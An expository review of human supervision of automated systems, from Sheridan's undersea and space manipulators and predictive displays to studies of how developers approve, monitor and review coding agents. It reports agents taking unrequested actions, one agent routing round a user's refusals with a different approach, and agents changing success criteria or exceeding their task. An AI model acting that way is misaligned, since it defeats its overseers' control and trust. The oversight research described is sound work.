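| Average time spent (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but let more of the unrequested actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so a person approved every one that went ahead. A filter that refers hard cases to people therefore depends on how well they judge those cases.

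The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show much fatigue, and Yan added some participants to the third group without random assignment. Participants may also have welcomed some of the extra actions. In the first group, 88% approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had asked for.

### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

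Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. The reports of careful reading are also somewhat doubtful, because few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, though those testers were a different group of people. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

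Almost all of the practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Most took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and with unexpected requests (63.6%). More than half said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data or full administrator rights. The practitioners also considered whether they could undo the action, and one relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

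One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single command. They also warn against systems that learn from past approvals, because a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than what the user wants.

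The findings come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. But the practitioners save their attention for actions that are hard to undo, which fits the calculation above.

### Shorter steps for riskier work

The formula uses a single error rate for the whole task, but real tasks have easy and hard stretches. If one action in 100 goes wrong during a hard stretch, the best number of actions between approvals falls from 110 to about 35. Operators of remote arms also made shorter movements, judging the length by eye, when they had to fit a peg into a hole.

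Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a fuller model in which each action can have its own error rate and review time. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise total expected time. In one example with five actions, the first two succeed 70% of the time and the other three 85% to 90% of the time. The second and third actions each get their own check, and the last two share one.

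Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents as they filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person worked both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The simulated agents got between 7% and 12.5% of their actions wrong. For an agent with an error rate of 0.1%, checks that frequent would take more time than they saved.

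The benefit also depended on when the mistake occurred. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, because the agent would otherwise have built the rest of the task on it. They cut the time by about 2% for mistakes in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late ones. A supervisor who can spare only one extra check should therefore place it near the start, where it can also reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task.

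## Supervised manipulators for undersea work

McCandlish expected his automatic routines to save time on a delayed link, but the results did not support this. Two operators placed the simulated block in its hole under manual control, then repeated the task with all three routines available. The table gives his averages, where a command is any change the operator made to a knob or switch.

| | No delay, by hand | No delay, with routines | 12.8-second delay, by hand | 12.8-second delay, with routines |
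|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator: seconds | 90 | 140 | 210 | 207 |
| First operator: commands | 20.0 | 18.7 | 30.3 | 20.5 |
| Second operator: seconds | 91 | 129 | 230 | 286 |
| Second operator: commands | 22.0 | 17.1 | 24.2 | 16.4 |

Without a delay, the routines made the task take about 50% longer, which irritated both operators. With the delay, one operator took about as long with the routines as without them, and the other took longer. Yet with the routines, both gave about a third fewer commands, found the delayed task much easier and seemed less strained. One objected when asked to go back to working by hand. McCandlish concluded that the routines eased the perceptual burden more than they saved time.

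The design of the routines may explain the lost time, since they stopped all motion before proceeding and searched for the hole one small step at a time. The operators also had to learn when to use the routines. At first they assumed that they only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and timing between routines. Supervising took more training than direct control. McCandlish also reports, on anecdotal evidence, that operators tended to want a picture while a routine ran, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended.

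### From deep space to the sea floor

In 1967, with deep space in mind, Ferrell and Sheridan made the general case for closing the fast control loop at the remote end. In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) add that the link then carries far less data, because one short coded instruction stands for many movements and the remote computer sends back only what the supervisor needs to know.

Supervisory control was attractive undersea because remote vehicles kept people out of danger and were cheap to run, but worked slowly. In 1966, a hydrogen bomb lay on a slope off Palomares in Spain, still attached to its parachute. The crewed submersible *Alvin* became entangled while marking the bomb and then stayed clear of it, and a remotely operated vehicle made the attachments and raised it. In the cost estimates for underwater welding that Brooks and Sheridan cite, remote vehicles had the lowest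 cost per hour on the bottom at any depth beyond about 40 metres. But human divers worked about four times as fast as any manipulator, so a vehicle that cost half as much per hour as a diver would still double the cost of a job.

Most remote vehicles hung on a cable, which carried signals without a noticeable delay but was heavy and dragged through the water. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1,600 metres a second in water. At 6,100 metres, deep enough to reach 98% of the ocean floor, pictures and commands each take 3.8 seconds to travel between the vehicle and the surface. The acoustic link that Brooks and Sheridan describe carries only 30,000 bits a second, a hundredth of what an optical fibre carried at the time. A coarse picture of 128 by 128 points in four shades of grey contains about 33,000 bits, so sending it adds at least a second.

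Infrequent pictures may matter less than delayed responses. McCandlish let an experienced operator see the screen for 0.6 seconds out of every 4.2. The task took 127 seconds when these glimpses showed motion and 128 when they were stills. A less experienced operator took longer with stills (176 seconds against 140) but did the runs with stills first, so practice may explain the difference.

Brooks and Sheridan thought that giving up the cable made no sense under manual control, but they expected that under supervisory control the vehicle's freedom of movement would make up for the poorer link. Even a vehicle on a cable could lose its camera view in muddy water or its connection to the surface, and would then need to continue, stop or return by itself.

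### The 1978 definition and the ten levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the whole problem, from sensors and control languages to models of the operator. Its definition of supervisory control is close to the strict one. The machine makes its own decisions, but only for short periods and under restricted conditions, and the person may sometimes operate it directly.

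Their report also contains the scale of ten levels of automation that later writers have quoted ever since.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes all the decisions and gives the computer only the carrying out |
| 2 | The computer helps by listing the options |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
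| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

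A coding agent that asks for approval before each command works at level 5. Auto mode, described in the previous section, comes closer to level 7 for the actions it allows.

### How SUPERMAN worked

Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's, built a working supervisory system called SUPERMAN. It used a pair of linked arms from Argonne National Laboratory. The operator held the master arm, and the slave arm, which had six degrees of freedom, did the work. A computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, which the laboratory called Murphy, sat between the two arms.

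The system was always in one of a few states. Besides a plain stop, these were:

| State | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Standby | The operator moves the slave arm by hand, chooses a method of manual control or starts a program |
| Define | The operator enters a new program |
| Edit | The operator changes, inserts, copies or deletes lines of the program |
| Execute | The computer runs the program and suspends manual control |
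| Takeover | The operator has overridden the computer, and the system brings the two arms back into line |

The operator entered most commands with single buttons, partly by demonstration. To teach a position, the operator moved the slave arm there and pressed a button. Other commands closed the hand with a chosen force, moved it a set distance, compared a force with a threshold or jumped to another line. The program for unscrewing a nut shows how they fit together:

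1. The operator declares the program "relative", because nobody knows in advance where the nut will be.
2. The operator places the slave hand on a nut and records the position.
3. A command closes the hand.
4. The operator turns the hand by half a turn and records the new position.
5. A command pulls the hand back a short way.
6. A test compares the resistance with a threshold. If the resistance is high, the nut is still on the bolt, so the hand moves forward again, lets go and returns to the position in step 2 for another half-turn.
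7. If the resistance is low, the nut is free and the program ends with the nut in the hand.

The operator could join this to a second program that dropped the nut in a box and save both under one button. The box program was "absolute", because the box was fixed to the vehicle and the arm could always repeat the same joint movements.

The relative program had to work on nuts in any position. SUPERMAN did this by storing each taught position as a displacement from the first one. If S_old is the hand's starting position and orientation during teaching, H_old a later taught position and S_new the starting position on a new nut, all written as matrices, the new target is:

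H_new = S_new × S_old⁻¹ × H_old

The last two terms give the movement relative to the hand's starting pose, and the first applies it to the new starting pose. A pull that moved the hand horizontally away from a nut on a wall therefore becomes an upward pull from a nut on the floor. The operator had to line the hand up with each new nut, so the computer did not have to find the nut in an image. Computer vision was then too expensive and unreliable for that.

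SUPERMAN had no touch sensors and estimated the force on the hand from the torque at the joints. This estimate was enough to close a control loop in the strict sense. A program for threading a bolt turned it once while monitoring the torque, and treated a high reading as a sign of crossed threads. It then pulled back gently on the bolt, and too little resistance meant the threads had not engaged. Otherwise, the program tightened the bolt to a set torque and returned control to the operator.

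As the program ran, a marker on the screen moved through it line by line, and the operator could also run it one step at a time. If the arm hit something, the computer backed it away to relieve the force, sounded a rapid beep and waited for the operator to continue or stop. As a general rule, Brooks and Sheridan wanted the interface to be unobtrusive while person and computer worked on a task together, but they wanted the operator to notice when control passed between them. The master arm therefore gave a small jerk whenever it received control.

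### The mismatch at takeover

The operator could override a running program by pulling on the master arm. But only the slave arm had moved while the program ran. If the slave had simply started copying the master again, it would have jumped to the master's position, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

An aircraft's autopilot avoids this problem because the pilot's stick commands a rate of change, and a manipulator controlled by speed avoids it for the same reason. For position control, Brooks and Sheridan considered having the master follow the slave throughout, so that their positions always matched. They rejected this because some of the computer's motions were too complicated for the operator's hand to follow.

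SUPERMAN instead kept the difference between the arms at the moment of takeover and then reduced it at a steady rate. To use invented numbers, if the slave was 20 centimetres to the right of where the master would put it, and the system removed 2 centimetres a second, the arms would match after 10 seconds. Until then, the slave would drift left even if the operator held the master still.

A faster correction would end the mismatch sooner but disturb the operator more, while a slower one could leave it in place for the whole emergency. A mismatch is confusing because when the joints of the two arms are at different angles, pushing the master forward may move the slave partly sideways. Brooks and Sheridan chose a starting correction rate after experiments on accuracy and speed, and let the operator raise it by holding down a button, since the computer could not determine how much precision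 the emergency required. Small mismatches usually disappeared before the operator noticed them. Programs that ran to the end avoided the problem by returning the slave arm to its starting position before giving back control.

### Manual against supervisory control

*Superman* and a shorter paper by Brooks and Sheridan, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared SUPERMAN's programs with four kinds of manual control. From easiest to hardest for the operator, these were a master arm with force feedback, a master arm without it, a joystick that set the slave arm's speed, and a set of on-off switches. Operators watched through one or two television views. With no delay and no limit on picture quality, the conditions favoured manual control.

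Seven people took part: Brooks himself, with over 200 hours of practice, four trained subjects with about 20 hours each, and two untrained ones with 3 hours. They fetched a tool from a rack and put it back, removed a nut, sorted 13 blocks into two buckets, turned a valve, and filled a bucket with plastic beads that stood in for soil. Only one person did the valve and digging tasks. The full design called for 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan cut this to 680, because the computer's part of a task took the same time whichever manual control the operator used. They split the total into two parts:

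task time = time for the operator to set up the task + time for the computer to perform it

For the nut and the valve, they calculated the supervised time by adding the computer's fixed time to the time operators had taken to reach the nut or valve by hand. They did not run the supervised version separately.

| Task | Manual controls that were faster than supervisory control |
|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Master arm with force feedback |
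| Returning a tool | Master arm with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Master arm with force feedback |
| Sorting blocks | Master arm, with or without force feedback |
| Turning a valve, one view | None |
| Turning a valve, two views | The simpler controls |
| Digging | Master arm, with or without force feedback |

Brooks and Sheridan conclude that supervisory control improved on every manual method except the master arm with force feedback. But in sorting and digging, a master arm without force feedback was also faster than supervisory control. The advantage over the joystick and switches was much more consistent. It was largest for fetching and returning tools, where the supervisor only had to press a button. Untrained subjects gained more than trained ones.

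A computer could in principle match or beat an operator's speed by copying the operator's best movement, but SUPERMAN spent time on calculations and followed rigid paths, while people adapted their movements as they went. Operators generally made fewer errors under supervisory control, though the difference from the master arm with force feedback was sometimes slight. Supervision also introduced a new error, in which subjects sometimes pressed the wrong button and sent a block to the wrong bucket. Brooks and Sheridan noticed afterwards that they had given subjects rest breaks between manual runs, because of complaints of fatigue and boredom, but had run the supervised trials back to back. This hints that supervision may have been less tiring and boring, but they had not planned the comparison.

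The times also leave out the time spent writing the programs. If a program takes 10 minutes to write and saves 30 seconds per nut, the supervisor has to remove 20 nuts to recover the time spent writing it. Sheridan and Verplank had suggested that supervision, with programming included, would outperform manual control once a task became complex enough. Brooks and Sheridan's results neither confirmed nor refuted this, partly because the two researchers had chosen the tasks for their relevance to marine work and had no independent measure of complexity.

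They expected a delay to widen the advantage but did not have time to test it. An earlier experiment supports this expectation for at least one task. Hill and Bliss (1971), in *Tactile Perception Studies Related to Teleoperator Systems*, had one person, apparently Hill, unscrew a nut and drop it in a small container, twice under each condition. The program resembled SUPERMAN's but also tested whether the nut was free by trying to pull it away. With a delay of 2.6 seconds, about the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return, the task took less than a fifth as long with the program as under manual control. The part the program carried out took the same time with and without the delay.

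That result is far better than McCandlish's, and the difference in tasks may explain why. Unscrewing a nut repeats the same few movements five or six times, and each one adds more waiting when done by hand. Hill and Bliss had the computer do all of these movements. McCandlish's operators still steered the block between routines, so many of the waits remained.

### What the ten levels leave out

SUPERMAN is hard to place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The operator chooses the nut and lines up the hand, which suggests level 1, but the computer then decides after every half-turn, without consulting the operator, whether the nut is free, which suggests level 7.

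Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and other researchers on human-machine teamwork object to the levels in general because they describe one isolated decision and who makes it, which hides how the person and the machine depend on each other during the work. SUPERMAN's program works only if the operator has aligned the hand properly, and the operator can step in sensibly only if the display shows which line is running. Without that display, the system would be much harder to supervise, but its level would be the same. The levels also don't indicate that the two arms may be 20 centimetres apart when the operator takes over.

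Defenders of the scale reply that a designer can give each function its own level. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later did this for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Defenders also point to experiments in which the level of automation affected how well supervisors performed after the automation failed. A designer also has to decide whether the machine needs permission to act, and the scale makes that choice explicit.

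Separate levels solve the problem of placing SUPERMAN, because the operator's choice of nut and the computer's test of the threads can each have their own level. But the levels still don't show what the operator and the computer need from each other. Brooks and Sheridan had to work that out case by case, including details such as the jerk in the master arm.

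## How developers supervise coding agents

Sheridan developed his five functions mainly for machines that followed fairly exact instructions, but a coding agent chooses much of its own approach. Park and colleagues examined how well the functions describe developers supervising such agents, and arrived at seven stages.

The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each on a task from their own projects, using their usual agents. One fixed bugs with orders in a trading system, and another built a website that analyses chess mistakes. The participants thought aloud while working, then spent about half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers built a first framework from eight sessions and compared it with each of the other eleven, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop. They then used the revised framework to analyse 102 discussion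 threads, with 12,912 comments, from three developer communities on Reddit.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers about overseeing coding agents in July and August 2025. The paper describes four forms of oversight. In a priori control, the developer sets limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out the goal and the approach together. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Post-hoc review means checking and correcting the finished work.

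The table sets the seven stages beside Sheridan's functions and these four forms. The matches in the last column are approximate.

| Stage | What the developer does | Sheridan's function | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and approach | Plan, and the first teach | Co-planning |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | Monitor | Real-time monitoring |
| Wait | Leaves the agent working and does something else | None | None |
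| Review | Checks the finished work | Part of monitor | Post-hoc review |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Intervene, then teach | Post-hoc review |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Intervene | Post-hoc review |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files for later tasks | Learn | A priori control |

### The plan as the first instruction

SUPERMAN's operator first planned the work and then taught it to the computer. Park's participants rarely needed a separate teaching step, and one said that "the planning itself was the teaching". They wrote their plans in ordinary language with enough detail for the agent to act on, so the plan was also the first instruction.

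Suppose a developer maintains a theatre's booking website and wants customers to be able to cancel their tickets. Under the plan, customers get a refund if they cancel at least 24 hours before the performance. The plan also lists the files the agent may change and prohibits changes to the payment code. The developer asks the agent to look for gaps, and the agent asks what happens to tickets bought with gift vouchers. The developer adds a sentence about vouchers and reads the plan again. Park and colleagues treat this repeated revision as a loop within planning, which ends when the developer is satisfied and the agent starts work.

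How much detail a plan needs is hard to judge. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed sometimes explained things that seemed too obvious to mention, such as which programming language to use. They also found that agents misread goals or overlooked constraints when a plan left too much open. Some wrote the central code themselves and had the agent build on it, while others divided the work into small pieces they could test separately.

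### Watching and waiting

While an agent worked, participants sometimes read its reasoning, commands and file changes, and occasionally sent it another message without stopping it. At other times they planned a different task, supervised another agent or watched YouTube. They regarded this as waiting rather than monitoring, and could switch between the two several times in one run. Sheridan's supervisor also gives instructions only intermittently, so his framework allows for waiting, but none of his five functions describes it.

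Waiting counts as supervision because it has a large effect on the loop delay, even though the developer does nothing for the agent in that time. The theatre's developer watches for two minutes, notices the agent writing a new email template and tells it to use the existing one. The developer then turns to other work for 20 minutes. Just after the developer turns away, the agent finds that the database stores a performance's date and start time separately, and it counts the 24 hours back from midnight at the start of that date instead of from the start time. At one action every 10 seconds, the agent has taken 120 actions since the mistake when it finishes.

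The developer might have missed the mistake even while watching. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, but watching often felt like wasted time. They mostly found the agent's record of its work hard to follow. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

Pu and colleagues then logged what 16 people did while agents made videos or web prototypes for them. With the ordinary interface, half of the waits lasted more than 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. They had to keep checking on the agent while doing something else, because it might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment.

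In another condition, participants had a side panel where they could chat about the task and see what the agent had chosen where their instructions left the choice open. Time in other tabs fell to 13%, and six participants noticed unwanted choices before the run ended. A panel like this might have shown the theatre's developer that the agent was counting from midnight. But participants also found the work more demanding, with the median rating for mental demand rising from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. They used the panel for only about 15 minutes, and five said its novelty had made it more engaging.

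It is unclear how closely developers usually watch coding agents. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked through an agent's reasoning unprompted. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Dhanorkar's interviewees usually gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less, which left little to watch. The survey answer could also describe anything from constant attention to an occasional glance.

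### Review as a separate stage

Sheridan includes judging the result in monitoring, but Park's participants treated it as a separate stage that began when the agent had finished. They read the changes, ran tests and tried out the new feature, often several times, until they were confident it worked. One explained that a plan cannot capture everything the developer intends, so the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the developer sees those guesses only at review. The operator of a remote arm can usually see from one picture whether the peg is in the hole, but a change to a program may affect dozens of files and appear to work until somebody tries an unusual case.

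In the theatre example, the agent's tests all pass because the agent wrote them with the same midnight assumption. The developer then tries, at 10 on Friday morning, to cancel a ticket for a performance at 7:30 on Saturday evening. The site refuses the refund, even though the performance is more than 33 hours away.

Developers do not always check this thoroughly. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that their interviewees used:

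- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

Any of the first three could have let the theatre's mistake through, since the plan was right, the tests passed and the faulty line looked reasonable. One interviewee read every line, though, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Many interviewees were less strict with prototypes.

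Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers rely on tests less often than the interviews imply. To review an agent's code, 38% of respondents used automated tests, 63% compared the result with the requirements, and 56% inspected the changed lines. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Of ten supervisory activities, respondents most often rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding (59%).

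### Teaching again or fixing by hand

Park and colleagues split what Sheridan called intervening into two stages, teaching and manual fix, which both normally follow review. After teaching, the agent resumes work, and the developer monitors or waits again before the next review. After a manual fix, the developer goes straight back to review. A developer who sees a fundamental problem while monitoring stops the agent and returns to planning. An interviewee in the earlier study had also learned to stop and start again with a better prompt, because an agent redirected mid-run did not get back on track.

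The theatre's developer tells the agent to count from the start time and to add a test for evening performances. The developer then has to review the whole change again, because the agent may have altered other parts of it. Interviewees in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues complained about this repeated work. The developer also notices that the new button says "Terminate booking" and changes it to "Cancel booking" by hand, which is quicker than asking the agent.

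Manual fixes are not always easy. One interviewee wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, but first spent a long time understanding the agent's code. A developer who fixes an agent's code by hand starts with a mismatch between the code and their understanding of it, much as SUPERMAN's operator starts with a mismatch at takeover.

### Lessons that the agent can read

Like Sheridan's supervisor, developers can learn from a finished task. Park and colleagues found that they also write lessons into files that the agent reads in later work. This stage is optional, and participants sometimes skipped it. The theatre's developer adds a line to the project's instruction file that says the database stores dates and start times separately and any calculation must combine them. A month later, a colleague's agent reads the line before writing code that sends reminders on the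 day of a performance.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the same kind of file under a priori control. One of their interviewees called it the most important asset and constantly revised it. The two studies differ only in whether they place this work at the end of a task or before the next one begins.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether such files help. One study it cites found that instruction files reduced agents' running time and the amount of text they produced. Another found that agents follow explicit instructions well but that general project overviews do not help them. The theatre's new line is an explicit instruction, so it has a good chance of working.

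If somebody later combines the date and start time in one field, the line will also mislead every agent that reads it. Researchers call this kind of decay context rot. A developer who remembered the cancelled tickets might realise that the rule no longer applied, but the file may not explain why the rule exists. In one collection of rule files for agents, 74% of the instructions had no stated reason.

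### What supervision demands and how developers manage it

In the Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found three demands that recur across the stages. The first is keeping the agent's work in line with what the developer wants. Agents changed the criteria for success, added work nobody had requested or drifted further from the plan with each round of corrections. Wu and colleagues' survey also suggests this problem is common. Respondents most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% chose risky or destructive commands.

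The second demand is quality, since code that works may still be repetitive or hard to maintain. The third is understanding, because developers have to keep track of a program they are no longer writing themselves.

One of the three strategies is to put more effort into planning. Developers listed what the agent must leave alone and defined which test had to pass before the work counted as finished. Some had the agent interview them about missing details, or had a second model criticise the plan. Some said that with a good plan they could leave agents working for days.

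Some developers also give part of the supervision to other agents. One had an agent check another agent's work and send it back until nothing was left to correct. Another used separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice.

Developers also turned repeated corrections into reusable files and automatic checks. One kept a file of every mistake the agent made. Another preferred hooks, pieces of code that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. Hooks run every time, even late in a long session, when an agent may give written rules less weight.

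These strategies address the first two demands better than the third. If agents review each other's code until they find no more problems, the developer may see only the final version and have little idea how it works. Some developers compensated by writing difficult parts themselves, and one occasionally rewrote a risky function by hand to stay familiar with the code. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

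Nobody in these studies measured whether the strategies save time overall or improve the code. Developers reported the benefits, and they were judging methods they had chosen themselves. Brooks and Sheridan did not count the time spent writing programs for the arm, and the developers may similarly understate the time they spend on plans and automatic checks.

### How far to trust the seven stages

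For 30 of the 102 threads, Park and colleagues report how many passages they assigned to each stage.

| Stage | Review | Update assets | Plan | Teach | Wait | Monitor | Manual fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 366 | 230 | 204 | 127 | 74 | 73 | 40 |
| Share | 33% | 21% | 18% | 11% | 7% | 7% | 4% |

The counts measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. A developer may want to share a clever instruction file but has little to report about an hour of waiting. A passage about review may also describe a review done by an agent.

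The selection of threads also affects the counts. A language model searched thousands of threads for passages that matched one of the seven stages, and the researchers kept the threads with the most matches. This favours long, detailed discussions. Of the 102 threads kept, 96 came from communities devoted to Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because the model and the researchers were looking for these seven stages, they could easily have missed an eighth, so the threads illustrate the framework but do not test whether it has the right stages.

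The evidence for the stages comes mainly from the 19 participants, who worked on short tasks under observation. The researchers showed them Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams and told them they didn't have to follow it. Seeing it probably still made their diagrams closer to it, so the differences from Sheridan's framework are more convincing than the similarities.

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked their interviewees what they did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight for them. They acknowledge that this shaped their four forms of oversight. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers. For these reasons, the similar periods in the two studies are weak support for either one. It is more telling that developers in both studies put effort into planning to avoid corrections later, and that most of the correcting happened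 after the agent had finished.

The clearest difference is waiting, which is not one of the four forms. Developers have little reason to leave when an agent finishes within a minute. In the Reddit threads, from May to August 2026, developers described much longer runs and mentioned waiting about as often as monitoring.

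## Predictive displays for robots in space

A developer can do other work while a coding agent runs for twenty minutes, but an operator who works a remote arm by move-and-wait has only a few seconds between movements, too little time for anything else. A predictive display can remove many of these pauses. Before the delayed picture arrives, it shows the position a model predicts for the remote machine.

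Each command goes to both the remote arm and a computer model of the arm at the operator's station. The computer draws this model over the delayed video. Sheridan (1984) explains in *Review of Teleoperator Research* that the drawing appears where the real arm will be after the one-way delay, and where the video will show it after the full round trip.

Suppose signals take 1.5 seconds each way, and the operator spends one second moving the arm 10 centimetres to the right. The table shows how far each version of the arm has moved, in centimetres.

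| Seconds after the operator starts | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the screen | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Real arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Arm in the video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The operator sees the end of the movement after 4 seconds with video alone, but can start the next movement after 1 second with the model. If the operator pauses for the full delay, the video catches up with the drawing, and any remaining gap between them is the model's error.

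A predictive display shows a movement that the operator has already sent to the robot, whereas a preview shows one that has not been sent. If the model arm hits a strut on a predictive display, the real arm will probably hit it too. Kim, Schenker and Bejczy, in *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, describe a control station at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that offered both. In preview mode, the operator could rehearse a task on the model, record the rehearsal and play it back, or watch a sequence engineers had planned earlier. No commands reached the robot until the operator switched to execution. The researchers suggested replaying recorded motions automatically only in free space. They preferred manual control wherever the arm had to touch something, because the model might not match the site closely enough.

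### Steering by a marker

In the early 1960s, P. W. Braisted built a predictor at Stanford for a remotely controlled vehicle and tested it on a football field. He concluded that, with the predictor, people could drive nearly as well with a delay as without one. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966) gave the same kind of predictor a harder test in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*.

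Thirty Stanford students steered a simulated vehicle along a winding road printed on a roll of paper, which they saw through a television camera. A loop of magnetic tape delayed their steering commands by 2.6 seconds, as on a link to the Moon. The vehicle moved at 2, 3, 4 or 5 miles an hour, and the picture stayed level, rolled, pitched, or rolled and pitched together. Every student drove each combination of speed and motion without delay, with delay, and with both delay and the predictor, for a total of 48 runs of 90 seconds each. Only the last 60 seconds of each run counted.

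The predictor was a marker that showed where the vehicle would be 2.6 seconds later. If X(t) is the position calculated from every steering command since the start of the run, and D is the delay, the marker's lead over the vehicle is:

lead = X(t) – X(t – D)

The subtraction keeps old errors from building up, because a mistake in the calculation appears in both terms after 2.6 seconds and cancels out. At 5 miles an hour, the marker ran 5.8 metres ahead of the vehicle.

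Leslie and colleagues report their results as ratios of variances. The table gives the square roots of these ratios, which show how far drivers typically strayed as a multiple of how far they strayed on the same road at the same speed without delay.

| | Level, 2 mph | Level, 5 mph | Roll and pitch, 2 mph | Roll and pitch, 5 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, no predictor | 5.8 | 11.2 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
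| Delay, with predictor | 3.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 6.5 |

The predictor cut the typical deviation in all 16 combinations of speed and motion, by 11% to 42%. But Braisted's conclusion did not hold in the simulator. Even with the predictor, drivers on a level road at 5 miles an hour strayed almost seven times as far as they did without delay.

Most of the drivers thought the predictor gave them little or no help. Leslie and colleagues suspected that it frustrated them, because they could see the marker wander off the road even when they were steering well. The marker also ignored roll and pitch, so it may have misled drivers in runs with those motions, and the benefit tended to be smaller when the picture pitched. The experimenters did not check how much each driver used the marker. The screen often showed the road several delays ahead, so a driver could steer by the road instead.

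A predictor can also fill the gaps between infrequent pictures. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank simulated a submersible that sent one picture every 8 seconds, with a signal delay of 1 second each way. Without a predictor, the operator needed about 5 minutes and 40 pictures to follow one ridge on the seabed, which was half the course. With a moving symbol showing the vehicle's predicted position, the operator finished the whole course in 3 minutes with 23 pictures.

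When the operator could request pictures instead of receiving them at fixed intervals, he finished the course in about the same time with only a third to a half as many pictures. He drove faster between pictures, then stopped for about 10 seconds while each one arrived. He still used move-and-wait, but waited only for an occasional check on the model. Verplank called the results preliminary, and his simulated sea had no currents to push the vehicle off its predicted path.

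### From a line drawing to the phantom robot

In 1984, Noyes and Sheridan applied the idea to remote arms by laying a line drawing of the arm over the delayed video. According to the abstract of Sheridan's review, the display reduced completion times "by 50-150 percent" with delays of 1 to 3 seconds. This range cannot be literally true, because a 100% reduction would mean the task took no time.

The figure makes sense if it compares the time saved with the shorter time:

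(time without display – time with display) ÷ time with display = 0.5 to 1.5

On this reading, a task that took 100 seconds with the display took 150 to 250 seconds without it, so the display cut the time by 33% to 60%. Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, in *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, credit Noyes and Sheridan with a time improvement of over 70%. That figure fits the same range if it means operators worked 70% faster, but not if it means the time fell by 70%. The abstract gives no completion times that could show which reading is correct.

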